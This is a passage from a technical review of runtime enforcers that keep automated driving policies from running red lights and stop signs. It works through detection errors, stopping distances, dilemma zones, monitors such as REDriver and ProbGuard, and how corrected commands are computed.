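Schmidt and colleagues trained their detectors for TLS-Assist, an add-on for driving systems built around a large language model. TLS-Assist goes by the color that the majority of lights in view show, without using a map to determine which light applies to the car. If there is no clear majority, it prioritizes red, then yellow, then green. The majority rule fails at a junction with two green lights for through traffic and one red arrow for the left-turn lane, because TLS-Assist reports a green light to a car waiting to turn left.

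TLS-Assist then smooths the result over three frames. It gives the current frame a weight of 3, the one before it 2, and the oldest 1. It multiplies each frame's weight by 3 for red, 2 for green, 1 for yellow and 0 for no detection, then outputs the color with the highest total. If the detector reports red after two greens, red totals 9 and green totals 6, so the output changes to red at once.

By the same calculation, TLS-Assist also reports a single false red immediately. But a new yellow after two greens gets 3 points to green's 6, so the system reports green for one more frame. This contradicts its tie-breaking order, which puts yellow ahead of green.

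TLS-Assist converts the result into a fixed sentence, such as "Red light ahead, stop the vehicle!", and adds it to the language model's text input. It is not an enforcer because it never changes the model's output, so the driving system can still run a red light after receiving a correct warning.

In CARLA, warnings about lights alone reduced red-light infractions by 64 percent for a driving system called BEVDriver and by 13 percent for another called LMDrive. Adding warnings about signs brought LMDrive's reduction to 28 percent, but its driving score fell from 46.1 to 42.6. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the combined messages were redundant or contradictory. Most of LMDrive's red-light infractions remained even though the detector was nearly perfect. The majority vote may explain some of these, but a text warning also cannot make the car stop.

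### Where an enforcer can get its information

A separate perception model, as in M4PC, works with a sealed driving policy and may detect a light that the policy missed. Its main drawback is the extra computation, but an enforcer for a few rules may not need a network as large as UniAD. The two YOLO11 detectors in TLS-Assist take about 26 milliseconds per frame if they run one after the other. They locate lights and signs only in the 2D image, so another component has to supply the distance and the lane.

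The safety guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues attached to TFv6 uses the policy's own detections. For red lights, it relies mainly on TFv6's overhead map and falls back on its object detections. Reusing these detections adds little computation and lets the guard intervene when the policy detects a red light but drives on anyway, though the guard cannot help when the policy misses the light.

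A detailed map can record where each light stands and which lanes it controls, which is hardest to determine with camera-based methods. The software projects the light's mapped position into the camera image and reads the color there. Schmidt and colleagues note that this requires detailed maps made in advance, and that errors in the car's estimated position shift the projection. A three-degree error in the estimated heading shifts the projected position of a light 60 meters away by about 3 meters, nearly the width of a lane. Maps also go out of date, and they do not include temporary lights or the flashing lights of a stopped school bus, a signal that Waymo's robotaxis have failed to obey.

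A traffic light can also send its state by radio. Under existing standards, one message gives the current state of each group of signals, and often the time of the next change, while another gives the lanes each group controls. Glare and parked trucks do not affect these messages. But many intersections don't transmit them, ordinary stop signs transmit nothing, and the car has to verify that a message is genuine and know which lane it is in.

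For a service confined to a mapped area, the most sensible combination is a map to link each traffic light to its lane, a camera to read the light's color, and radio messages as a check where they exist. A car that has to be able to drive anywhere can't depend on maps or radio messages, so it has to use its camera to match lights to lanes, with the error rates above.

### When the policy and the enforcer miss the same light

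An enforcer protects the car only if it detects the red lights that the driving policy would run. The numbers below are assumptions chosen to show how much this matters.

Suppose a policy runs 2 percent of red lights, and an enforcer misses 5 percent of red lights. If the errors are independent, the enforcer misses 5 percent of the lights that the policy runs. The car then runs 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1 percent of all red lights, and the enforcer prevents 95 percent of the violations.

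Now suppose the enforcer misses 60 percent of the red lights that the policy would run, because the same conditions cause both to fail. The car then runs 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012, or 1.2 percent, of all red lights, so the enforcer prevents only 40 percent of the violations.

The enforcer's average miss rate can be 5 percent in both cases. In the second, the enforcer and the policy miss the same 1.2 percent of red lights, and the enforcer misses another 3.8 percent at which the policy stops by itself. A supplier's report that the enforcer detects 95 percent of red lights therefore does not show how much protection it gives. The developer has to measure the miss rate on the lights that the policy runs, and a test with 1,000 red lights would produce only about 20 of these. Even if the enforcer detected all 20, its true miss rate on such lights could be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

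Shared errors are likely because M4PC receives the same sensor data as the policy. If low sun washes out the camera image or a truck hides the traffic light, the second network's input is no better than the first's. Two networks trained on similar data may also fail on the same unusual lights. The safety guard shares even more with its policy. If half of the 2 percent came from lights that TFv6 failed to detect, the guard could not prevent those violations, and at least 1 percent would remain.

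This arithmetic assumes that the enforcer can only make the car brake. But M4PC's rule 3 requires throttle on a clear road when the scene graph contains no red or yellow light and no stop sign. If UniAD misses a red light on an otherwise clear road, M4PC replaces a correct braking command with throttle. If the red-light rule stops the car at every detected red light and rule 3 drives it through every missed one, the policy's own command has no effect, and the car would run 5 percent of red lights, compared with 2 percent without the enforcer.

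Toledo and colleagues used both rules on Interfuser, but its red-light infractions did not fall when M4PC relied on sensed scene graphs. Rule 3 may have contributed to this. An enforcer should never require acceleration just because it has failed to detect a red light.

### False alarms

Besides missing red lights, an enforcer can report red when the light is green or when the red light is for another lane. Suppose the policy stops needlessly at 1 percent of green lights, and the enforcer wrongly reports red at 2 percent of them. An enforcer that can only brake cannot prevent the policy's needless stops, and its false alarms add to the total. If the two errors are independent, they coincide at 0.02 percent of green lights, so the car stops needlessly at 1 + 2 − 0.02 = 2.98 percent. If the enforcer instead gives a false alarm at 60 percent of the green lights where the policy stops, the errors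 coincide at 0.6 percent and the total is 1 + 2 − 0.6 = 2.4 percent.

For a car that meets 50 red and 50 green lights a day, the assumed rates give these results:

| | Red lights run per day | Needless stops per day |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| With enforcer, independent errors | 0.05 | 1.49 |
| With enforcer, shared errors | 0.60 | 1.20 |

Shared errors reduce needless stops but remove most of the protection. Needless stops are also risky, because a driver behind doesn't expect a car to brake at a green light.

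Patiño Idarraga and colleagues use the guard's losses on familiar routes to measure how often it intervenes unnecessarily. On Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark whose scenarios TFv6 already handles well, the guard reduced the share of routes completed cleanly from 99.0 to 94.8 percent. They attribute this kind of loss to cautious safety distances, so it doesn't measure the rate of false detections.

A guard can also prevent false alarms by checking whether an obstacle lies within a corridor around the planned path, as Patiño Idarraga and colleagues do. A guard that brakes for anything inside a fixed box ahead will stop for cars parked at the curb and for oncoming traffic on a bend. The corridor check depends on the policy's plan, however, so an error in the plan puts the corridor in the wrong place.

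### Reducing the errors, and what it costs

Tracking a light over several frames removes brief errors. Suppose a detector wrongly reports red in 0.1 percent of frames, independently each time. Over 100 frames, the chance of at least one false red is about 10 percent, but the chance of three false reds in a row is about one in ten million. In practice, the benefit is much smaller because glare or a confusing reflection usually lasts for many frames.

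Waiting for a third frame also takes time. At 20 checks a second, the two extra frames take 0.1 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 meters. At one check a second, it would travel 28 meters. The safety guard also uses tracking to keep responding for a short time after a confirmed obstacle disappears from view. This covers brief gaps in detection, but the car may keep braking for an obstacle that has gone.

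A confidence threshold sets how certain the detector must be before the enforcer acts. Suppose a lower threshold cuts missed reds from 5 to 2 percent and raises false reds from 2 to 6 percent. With independent errors and the same 100 lights a day, the car runs one fewer red light about every 33 days but makes about 66 more needless stops in that time. Whether the lower threshold is worthwhile depends on how dangerous each kind of error is on the roads where the car drives.

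The safety guard scales its red-light limit with its confidence in the detection, so an uncertain detection restricts the command partly instead of switching the limit fully on or off. This works well far from the junction, where mild braking gives the detector time to produce a more confident result. Close to the stop line, partial braking at a real red light may slow the car without stopping it in time.

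Using different types of sensor is the most direct remedy for shared failures, but it helps more with obstacles than with traffic lights. In one test, TFv6 drove toward a painted wall that it had mistaken for open road, and the guard's radar check detected a solid object. Radar can't detect the color of a light, however. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), finds that cameras remain the main sensor for lights and signs, with lidar and radar only in a supporting role. A second camera with a different exposure setting can help with glare, and one in a different position can help when a truck blocks the view, but either requires more hardware and calibration.

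A system with two detectors also needs a rule for when they disagree, and for red lights it is safer to brake if either one reports red. Suppose each detector misses 5 percent of red lights and mistakes 2 percent of green lights for red, and their errors are independent. If the car brakes when either detector reports red, misses fall to 0.25 percent and false alarms rise to 3.96 percent. If it brakes only when both do, false alarms fall to 0.04 percent but misses rise to 9.75 percent.

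Even when every camera is blinded, a map can show where to expect a traffic light. If the cameras can't find a light that the map shows at the next junction, the enforcer's information is incomplete, and it can slow the car and treat the light as red until a camera reads it. This will delay the car when a tall truck blocks the cameras' view or when the map shows a light that no longer exists. If the light has failed, the car will need a separate rule that lets it cross.

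## Deciding when to step in

An enforcer that detects a red light must also start braking while the car can still stop before the line. How early it must start depends mainly on the car's speed.

### Stopping distance

Suppose a car travels at speed *v* and brakes at a constant rate *a*. It takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop, at an average speed of *v*/2, so it covers *v*²/(2*a*). Before that, it travels at full speed for a delay *δ*, which covers capturing the image, detecting the light, checking the rule and building up brake pressure. The stopping distance is therefore

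*d* = *v*²/(2*a*) + *vδ*

M4PC's stop-sign rule takes effect 10 meters from the sign, whatever the car's speed. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and hard braking of 8 m/s², a car can stop within 10 meters only if it is traveling at about 38 km/h or less. From 50 km/h it needs about 16 meters. If the enforcer reacts 10 meters from the sign at that speed, the car travels 4.2 meters before it starts braking and passes the sign at about 36 km/h.

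| Speed | Stopping distance, hard braking (8 m/s²) | Stopping distance, comfortable braking (3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 6.8 m | 14.1 m |
| 50 km/h | 16.2 m | 36.3 m |
| 70 km/h | 29.5 m | 68.8 m |

No fixed trigger distance suits every speed. A trigger at 69 meters would allow a comfortable stop from 70 km/h, but it would make a car at 30 km/h start braking 55 meters too early. The enforcer should calculate the distance from the current speed, using a braking rate that the road surface allows. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², stopping from 50 km/h takes about 28 meters.

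At a red light, the safety guard by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop in the remaining distance, √(2*ad*), and calls for braking when the car is going faster. With a deceleration *a* of 3 m/s² and a distance *d* of 25 meters, the limit is 12.2 m/s, so a car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) has to brake and a car at 30 km/h does not. The guard subtracts a buffer from the distance instead of including a term for the delay in the formula. At 50 km/h, the buffer must be at least 4.2 meters to cover a 0.3-second delay.

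For a vehicle ahead, the guard does include the delay, and it subtracts the distance the other vehicle would need to stop. If a car at 50 km/h follows one at 30 km/h and both can brake at 8 m/s², the following car needs 16.2 meters to stop, including the delay, and the leading car needs 4.3, so the required gap is 11.9 meters. M4PC's 10-meter rule would trigger too late here as well.

### How often the enforcer checks

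An enforcer that checks the rules every *T* seconds may detect a red light up to *T* seconds late. At one check a second, a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 14 meters between checks, which can raise its hard-braking distance from 16 to 30 meters. With a 10-meter trigger, the car would be certain to stop in time only at about 22 km/h or less. At 50 km/h, twenty checks a second would add at most 0.7 meters.

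The system's delay also affects when it must step in. In tests by Sun and colleagues, REDriver's slowest check took less than 12 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels less than 20 centimeters. Detection usually takes longer than the rule check. A buyer should therefore ask for the total delay between the light changing and the car starting to slow down. If the trigger distance is based on a shorter delay, any guarantee that the car will stop in time no longer holds.

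### Why an enforcer cannot brake for every yellow

A car is traveling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when the light turns yellow for three seconds. With a reaction time of one second and comfortable braking at 3 m/s², it needs 15 + 37.5 = 52.5 meters to stop. If it keeps its speed, it covers 45 meters before the light turns red. A car between 45 and 52.5 meters from the line can therefore neither stop comfortably nor reach the line in time. Traffic engineers call this stretch the dilemma zone.

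The zone shrinks if the car reacts faster. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car can stop comfortably in 42 meters, so at every distance it can either stop or reach the line. Between 42 and 45 meters it can do either. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), however, the zone returns even with the shorter delay, because the car needs 72.7 meters to stop but covers only 60 during the yellow. A longer yellow also helps. At 15 m/s and a one-second reaction time, a yellow of 3.5 seconds would remove the zone.

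These figures are for a car that only has to reach the line before the light turns red. If it also has to clear the junction by then, which takes another 20 meters, it must be within 25 meters of the line when the yellow begins. With a one-second reaction time, the dilemma zone then runs from 25 to 52.5 meters before the line.

A rule that requires braking for every yellow light is unsafe when the car is already close to the line. At 15 m/s and 10 meters from the line, a car that brakes hard after 0.3 seconds stops 8.6 meters past the line, in the junction. If it drives on, it crosses the line more than two seconds before the light turns red. M4PC's traffic-light rule, as written, requires braking at any distance from a yellow light. Mild braking satisfies the rule, but it could leave the car moving slowly through the junction as the light changes.

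Braking for every yellow is also stricter than the law in much of Europe. *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* (Aniculaesei and Elhajji, 2025) cites the Vienna Convention, which harmonizes traffic law in most of continental Europe. The convention prohibits vehicles from passing a yellow light unless they cannot stop safely when it appears, and British law has a similar exception. Neither exception extends to a red light, so a driver in the dilemma zone who continues may still enter on red, which is illegal.

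To apply the exception, an enforcer needs the duration of the yellow light. It can get this from a map or from the light's radio messages, or default to the shortest yellow used locally.

### A monitor for the dilemma zone

Aniculaesei and Elhajji, from Chalmers University of Technology and TU Clausthal, built a runtime monitor for this problem. It finds traffic lights in the camera image, measures their distance with lidar, and compares that distance with the stopping distance and with the distance the car can cover before the yellow ends. Three rules written in LTL then determine how the car should respond:

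| Light | Distance to the stop line | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Red or yellow | Equal to the stopping distance | Brake progressively |
| Changes from green to yellow | Less than the stopping distance, but too far to pass on yellow | Emergency braking |
| Changes from green to yellow | Close enough to pass on yellow | Drive on |

Emergency braking may be harsher than the situation requires. In the example with a one-second reaction time, a car 45 meters from the line has 30 meters left to brake and can stop by decelerating at 3.75 m/s². That is slightly harder than comfortable braking and less than half the rate of hard braking. An enforcer could calculate the deceleration it needs and brake only that hard, so that the driver behind does not face an emergency stop.

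The rules also leave gaps. The progressive-braking rule requires the distance to equal the stopping distance exactly, but a car at 50 km/h moves 0.7 meters between checks even at 20 checks a second, so it will usually skip the exact value. The monitor's code instead uses an inequality with a margin, so it does not implement the formula as written. The other two rules apply only at the moment the light changes. If a truck hides the light until it is red and the car is already within its stopping distance, none of the three formulas applies. Aniculaesei and Elhajji acknowledge assuming that the monitor always sees the change, and they leave missed changes for future work.

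Two of the rules can also contradict each other. Suppose a car at 10 m/s has a delay of 0.3 seconds and a comfortable stopping distance of about 20 meters. If the light turns yellow when the car is 28 meters from the line, the car can reach the line in time, so the third rule lets it drive on. Less than a second later, the car is 20 meters away and the light is still yellow, so the first rule makes it brake. An enforcer should decide once, when the light turns yellow, and keep to that decision unless something new blocks the road.

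Aniculaesei and Elhajji tested the monitor in the AirSim simulator with a manually controlled car instead of an automated one. In 100 runs toward a red light on straight roads, at target speeds of 30, 50 and 70 km/h, the car committed no violations. The monitor responded 40 to 65 milliseconds after detecting the light. They conclude that the monitor deals effectively with the dilemma zone, but they give no separate results for cars that were in the zone when the light changed.

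In a second test, with one run at each of 27 distances, the monitor found every relevant light up to 76 meters away and none beyond. That range is enough for a comfortable stop from about 74 km/h, assuming a delay of 0.3 seconds. The monitor also mistook lights for other lanes for the car's own, one or two of them at 20 to 25 meters and three or four at less than 10 meters. An enforcer that reacted to one of those lights at 50 km/h would stop the car in the junction.

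### Checking the planned path

The stopping-distance formula does not include the policy's planned actions. If the policy already plans to brake, no correction is needed, and an enforcer with access to the plan can detect this. REDriver checks the whole plan, which covers eight seconds in the red-light example, and intervenes when the plan's robustness, its margin from breaking the rule, is at or below a threshold *θ*. At *θ* = 0, REDriver intervenes only when the plan breaks the rule. With a higher threshold, it also intervenes when the plan complies only narrowly, which allows for errors in the traffic forecast.

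Sun and colleagues ran Apollo through three junction scenarios 100 times at each threshold. The table gives the number of runs that complied with the traffic-light law and, in brackets, the share of plans that REDriver altered.

| Threshold | Double-lined junction | Single-direction junction | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo alone | 40 | 18 | 45 |
| 0 | 73 (5.1%) | 26 (2.5%) | 41 (9.0%) |
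| 0.5 | 93 (6.2%) | 88 (3.0%) | 53 (9.0%) |
| 0.9 | 99 (7.5%) | 96 (3.6%) | 42 (7.8%) |
| 1.0 | 80 (17.3%) | 35 (42.6%) | 43 (52.1%) |

Some caution helps a lot at the first two junctions, where Apollo's main fault was hesitating at a green light. It makes little difference at the T-junction, partly because Apollo's own stop command overrides the altered plan. When the threshold rises from 0.9 to 1.0, REDriver suddenly alters many more plans, and compliance at the first two junctions drops. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the many valid plans that have a robustness of exactly 1. REDriver's color codes may be one reason there are so many, since they can give a car passing a green light that value under the red-light rule.

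A developer can't choose the threshold by intuition. Sun and colleagues set theirs by first running Apollo many times in each scenario to see which robustness values occurred. But on the road, a developer would have to choose the threshold before the vehicle encountered the scenario.

The length of the plan also limits how early a plan-based enforcer can act. To stop the car comfortably with a 0.3-second delay, the enforcer has to detect the violation at least 2.6 seconds ahead at 50 km/h and at least 3.5 seconds ahead at 70 km/h. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a planner with a two-second horizon cannot properly handle a violation 2.1 seconds away. Their example is a car that is overtaking a long truck on a German highway and approaching a no-overtaking sign. Under their rule, the car must be in the rightmost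 lane when it passes the sign. Every short plan complies until the sign comes within the horizon, and by then the truck may block the car from returning to that lane.

One solution trains a neural network to estimate future rule compliance from the positions and speeds of surrounding vehicles and the distance to the next sign. The planner uses this estimate when comparing possible paths. The method requires access to the planner, so it would not work with a sealed driving system. It also assumes that the car detects the sign from 100 meters away, which at 108 km/h leaves only 3.3 seconds before it reaches the sign. A map that lists the signs would give the car much more time to finish overtaking or drop back.

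### Estimating the chance of a violation

The monitor ProbGuard (Wang and Wei, *PROBGUARD*, 2026) predicts violations from recorded drives instead of the current plan. Two of REDriver's developers, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, also worked on it. ProbGuard describes each moment of a drive by a few true-or-false statements taken from the rule, such as "yellow light ahead", "stop line ahead" and "car stopped". Each combination of true and false values is a state. ProbGuard counts how often each state follows another in the recordings and converts the counts into probabilities. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one.

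If a rule has a deadline, ProbGuard adds a countdown that starts when the rule begins to apply. The car breaks the rule if it hasn't complied when the countdown ends. During a drive, ProbGuard finds the current state and calculates the probability that the car will never break a rule. It raises a warning when that probability falls below a threshold.

For example, suppose 60 percent of recorded cars approaching a yellow light began to brake and 40 percent did not. Of those that braked, 98 percent complied with the rule, compared with 40 percent of the others. A car that has just met the yellow light therefore has about a 0.75 chance of complying (0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it then fails to brake, its chance drops to 0.4. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would warn at that point, but one with a threshold of 0.3 would not.

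Wang and Wei compared ProbGuard with REDriver on Apollo in seven scenarios that lead to violations. These are the average warning times in seconds:

| Rule | ProbGuard, 0.3 | ProbGuard, 0.5 | ProbGuard, 0.7 | REDriver, 0.4 | REDriver, 0.8 | REDriver, 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 0 | 0 | 15.84 |
| Red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 0 | 0 | 3.30 |
| No collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
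| Red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 0 | 0 | 3.53 |
| Red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 | 4.08 | 5.04 | 8.04 |
| No collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 | 0.58 | 1.18 | 1.71 |
| Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The longest warnings are of little use because they come with many false alarms. On drives without violations, ProbGuard raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.3, but its false-alarm rate was 75 percent at 0.5 and 100 percent at 0.7. A monitor that sounded the alarm at the start of every drive would give even longer warnings than the 38.66 seconds in the table.

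At 0.3, ProbGuard still warns much earlier than REDriver does at 0.4 or 0.8 in three of the seven scenarios, and somewhat earlier in a fourth. But two of its warnings, of 0.34 and 0.01 seconds, are too late for a car at 50 km/h, which needs about 1.2 seconds' warning to stop in time even with hard braking. The 0.77-second warning in the traffic jam would be enough below about 27 km/h. REDriver performs best at a setting of 1.2, where it altered 17 to 52 percent of plans in its own tests. Wang and Wei give no false-alarm rates for REDriver, so we can't tell from the table which monitor gives more warning for the same number of false alarms.

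Most of the 15.84 seconds for the yellow-light rule is the rule's own countdown. The car has 10 seconds to stop after it meets the yellow light, so the violation occurs only when those 10 seconds are over. The car could have crossed the line well before then.

ProbGuard's model has further weaknesses. The statements in the yellow-light rule record whether the car has stopped but not how fast it is going, so a car at 20 km/h and one at 70 km/h can be in the same state and receive the same probability. Wang and Wei used 30 recorded drives per scenario, but they calculate that they would need between 185 and 1,016 to estimate the true probability to within 0.1 at 95 percent confidence. For driving, they give any change of state that never occurred in the recordings a probability of zero, so the model can miss a rare sequence of states that leads to a violation.

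The choice of recordings may also explain some of the false alarms. Wang and Wei took their scenarios from a collection designed to produce violations. In a left-turn scenario, the model predicts a 47 percent chance of a collision for a slow-moving car even when no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is ahead. Such a model will probably overestimate the danger in ordinary traffic.

Each ProbGuard check takes about 100 milliseconds, and Wang and Wei suggest running one every 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. That interval is short enough for a warning that comes 10 seconds ahead, but a 0.34-second warning could fall between two checks. Because the model does not change during a drive, a developer could calculate the probabilities in advance and store them in a table. Wang and Wei did this for a household robot and cut the time per check to under 50 milliseconds.

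A predictor can also use the margins instead of true-or-false statements. Gressenbuch and Althoff, in *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*, trained neural networks on robustness values to predict when other vehicles on German highways would break a rule. This often worked better than predicting each vehicle's path and then checking it against the rule. They did not test the method on a car's own driving policy, but its inputs would preserve the differences in speed and distance that ProbGuard's states can lose.

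### Acting early or acting needlessly

In principle, the threshold depends on how much worse one error is than the other. If running a red light is 50 times as bad as a needless stop, an enforcer that has to decide immediately should brake whenever the chance of a violation exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. In ProbGuard's terms, that is a threshold of 0.98. ProbGuard already raises an alarm on every safe drive at 0.7, so its probabilities are not accurate enough for such a rule.

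But an enforcer usually doesn't have to decide immediately. At 50 km/h with a 0.3-second delay, a comfortable stop has to begin 36 meters from the line and a hard stop 16 meters from it. The car takes about 1.4 seconds to travel between these points. If the enforcer waits during that time, the policy may brake by itself, and the detector gets more images of the light. If it waits too long, it has to brake harshly. Starting the stop at 25 meters requires a deceleration of about 4.6 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

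The best moment to step in depends on how late the policy normally brakes. A developer can record when the policy starts braking at red lights where it stops correctly, and set the trigger just after the point by which it has almost always started. The intervention can cut the throttle before it brakes, because an unnecessary cut only slows the car slightly.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues found that their guard reduced collisions but made the car slower. The share of routes on which it drove too slowly rose from 72.3 to 92.0 percent, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. The researchers argue that benchmarks should not treat a cautious stop and a collision as the same kind of failure. That is reasonable for a single stop, but a robotaxi that repeatedly blocks a lane also creates risks for other people.

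### Releasing control

An enforcer that uses the same threshold to start and stop braking can switch rapidly between the two. Suppose it brakes whenever the car would have to decelerate at more than 3 m/s² to stop at the line. After a moment of slightly harder braking, the required deceleration falls below 3 m/s², so the enforcer releases the brakes. If the policy's commands would still take the car through the light, the car accelerates and the enforcer has to brake again. A lower threshold for release, such as 2 m/s², makes the switching less frequent. At a red light, it is better to keep the restriction in place until the light changes.

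REDriver checks each new plan Apollo produces and leaves it unchanged if it has enough margin. This returns control quickly without a separate release step, but the car can still alternate between altered and unaltered plans if their margins are close to the threshold.

For obstacles, the safety guard blocks the throttle until the object has left the planned path or is clearly pulling away. The guard checks a narrower corridor when the policy's waypoints swing steadily to one side, which suggests that the policy is steering around the object. Without this exception, the guard could hold the car behind a parked van indefinitely. The narrower corridor must still be at least as wide as the car.

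At a traffic light, the enforcer should release the car only after it has detected a green light for the car's lane in several images, not merely when it stops detecting the red light. Aniculaesei and Elhajji found that with a camera view narrower than 50 degrees, the light left the image when the car was less than about 10 meters away, so the camera may miss the light when the car is waiting at the line. Their monitor also misidentified other lanes' lights as the car's own most often at this range. A wider or upward-facing camera, a map that links each light to its lane, or a radio message from the light would make the release more reliable.

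## Correcting the driving command

An enforcer that steps in must choose a replacement for the policy's command. The simplest place to intervene is the last interface before the actuators, where the policy outputs a few numbers for throttle, brake and steering. Almost every driving system produces these numbers, so an enforcer there can work with many policies. But the enforcer can't tell from a throttle value where the policy is heading or what it plans to do next, which limits what the enforcer can correct.

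### The nearest permitted command

At every check, M4PC tests each rule's precondition to find the active rules, then intersects their permitted ranges to get the allowed set. If the policy's acceleration lies in that set, M4PC passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, M4PC replaces it with the nearest value in the set, a step called projection.

Suppose the light is red and no other rule is active, so the permitted range is −1 to −0.25. A proposed acceleration of 0.6 becomes −0.25, and so does a proposal of −0.1, which brakes too gently. A proposal of −0.7 is already in the range, so it doesn't change. If a stop sign also governs the lane and the car is moving, the stop-sign rule permits only −1. That is the only value in both ranges, so all three proposals become −1.

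M4PC intersects any number of ranges by taking the highest lower end and the lowest upper end. Toledo and colleagues point out that a developer with many rules could calculate the intersections in advance. This is easy for six rules, which have at most 64 combinations, and it would also reveal every combination that leaves no permitted command.

Toledo and colleagues choose the nearest allowed value to preserve as much of the policy's intended behavior as possible. But this means that at a red light, a policy that brakes too little always gets the weakest braking the rule allows.

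### Whether −0.25 stops the car

The effect of a brake command of 0.25 depends on the vehicle. CARLA's *RssRestrictor.cpp*, a source file from the simulator, converts a required deceleration into a brake value, and the same formula works in reverse:

deceleration = brake value × total brake torque / (mass × wheel radius)

CARLA's default maximum brake torque is 1,500 newton-meters per wheel, or 6,000 for four wheels. If we assume a 1,800 kg car with a wheel radius of 0.35 meters, full braking gives a deceleration of about 9.5 m/s², and a brake value of 0.25 gives about 2.4 m/s². The first figure is plausible for the simulator. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) measured average decelerations above 7 m/s² for CARLA's built-in autopilot, and as much as 15.6 m/s² from a low speed, which it calls unrealistic.

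A car braking at 2.4 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay needs about 45 meters to stop from 50 km/h. The table shows what happens if the policy keeps proposing throttle and M4PC keeps changing it to −0.25.

| Distance to the line when M4PC detects the red light | Result at −0.25 | Constant command that would stop the car at the line |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Stops 15 m before the line | −0.18 |
| 45 m | Stops at the line | −0.25 |
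| 30 m | Crosses the line at 30 km/h | −0.39 |
| 20 m | Crosses the line at 39 km/h | −0.64 |

In the last two rows, every command that M4PC sends complies with the red-light rule, but the car still runs the light. Toledo and colleagues guarantee that the corrected output sent to the actuators meets all active postconditions, but they don't guarantee where the car stops. This may be one reason Pylot still ran some red lights when M4PC had accurate scene graphs.

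The same issue makes the paper's two versions of the stop-sign correction behave very differently. The car can stop within the rule's 10 meters from at most about 22 km/h with the −0.25 command in the paper's introduction, and from about 40 km/h with the −1.00 in its list of rules. But that rule permits only −1.00, so it replaces a policy's smooth braking at −0.6 with an emergency stop. A developer who copies the rule should expect it to change almost every command near a stop sign, including good ones.

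Even if the enforcer calculates the braking it needs, as in the last column of the table, the same brake value doesn't always produce the same deceleration. On a 5 percent downhill slope, gravity reduces the deceleration by about 0.5 m/s², which lengthens the braking distance at −0.25 from 41 to 51 meters, not counting any delay. A heavier load also reduces the deceleration. The enforcer should therefore measure how quickly the car is slowing and adjust the command, or send the required deceleration to a brake controller that does this.

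CARLA already includes an enforcer of this type, based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of the distances a car must keep from other road users. One component works out which accelerations the model permits, and another, the restrictor, changes the driving command. The documentation, *RSS Sensor*, warns that simple throttle, brake and steering values may not achieve the required deceleration. It suggests that a real vehicle could use a control loop running more than 1,000 times a second.

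When RSS requires braking, the restrictor cuts the throttle and aims for the hardest deceleration in the permitted range, whereas M4PC would choose the gentlest. The restrictor's code has two faults that a developer should fix before reusing it. It overwrites the policy's brake command even if the policy was braking harder, and it doesn't limit the throttle when RSS permits only a small positive acceleration. A comment in CARLA's code marks the throttle limit as still to be written.

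### The safety guard's five limits

The safety guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues built for TFv6 represents the driving command as two numbers between −1 and 1, the throttle minus the brake (*u*) and the steering (*s*). Each of the guard's five rules limits one of these numbers.

| Rule | What the guard checks | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | A solid object in a corridor around the planned path | *u* |
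| Speed limit | Speed above the urban limit | *u* |
| Red light | Speed and distance to the stop line | *u* |
| Pedestrian | A person in the crossing corridor ahead, or about to enter it | *u* |
| Steering stability | Steering that is too sharp for the current speed | *s* |

The red-light limit starts from the safe speed, √(2*ad*), which comes from setting the braking distance *v*²/(2*a*) equal to the available distance *d*. The guard compares the safe speed with the car's actual speed *v* and converts the difference into a limit on the command:

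*u* ≤ (√(2*ad*) − *v*) / *v_c*

The constant *v_c* determines how strongly the guard reacts to each meter per second of excess speed. The guard limits the result to between −1 and 1. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues don't give a value for *v_c*, so the table uses an assumed value of 5 m/s, along with an assumed braking rate of 3 m/s². The car is traveling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), and the policy proposes 0.6.

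| Distance | Safe speed | Limit on *u* | Corrected command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 15.5 m/s | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 25 m | 12.2 m/s | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 15 m | 9.5 m/s | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| 10 m | 7.7 m/s | −1 | −1 |

M4PC would send −0.25 in all four rows. The guard allows some throttle at 40 meters, where the policy still has time to brake by itself, and requires full braking at 10 meters.

A less obvious weakness of the formula is that it calls for braking only while the car is above the safe speed, so the car has to stay slightly too fast all the way to the line to keep slowing down. With the values above and the brakes assumed earlier, a car that starts 25 meters away is still going about 13 km/h when the distance reaches zero, and it stops about 2 meters later. The guard's buffer before the stop line has to cover these 2 meters as well as the distance the car travels during the system's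 delay.

The pedestrian limit has the same form but uses the highest speed at which the car and the person could be closing on each other. The steering limit comes from a simple model of a car in a curve. At speed *v*, with a wheelbase *L* and the front wheels turned by a small angle, the sideways acceleration is roughly *v*² times the angle, divided by *L*. The steering command that produces the highest acceptable sideways acceleration *A* is therefore

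*s_max* = *AL* / (*g_s v*²)

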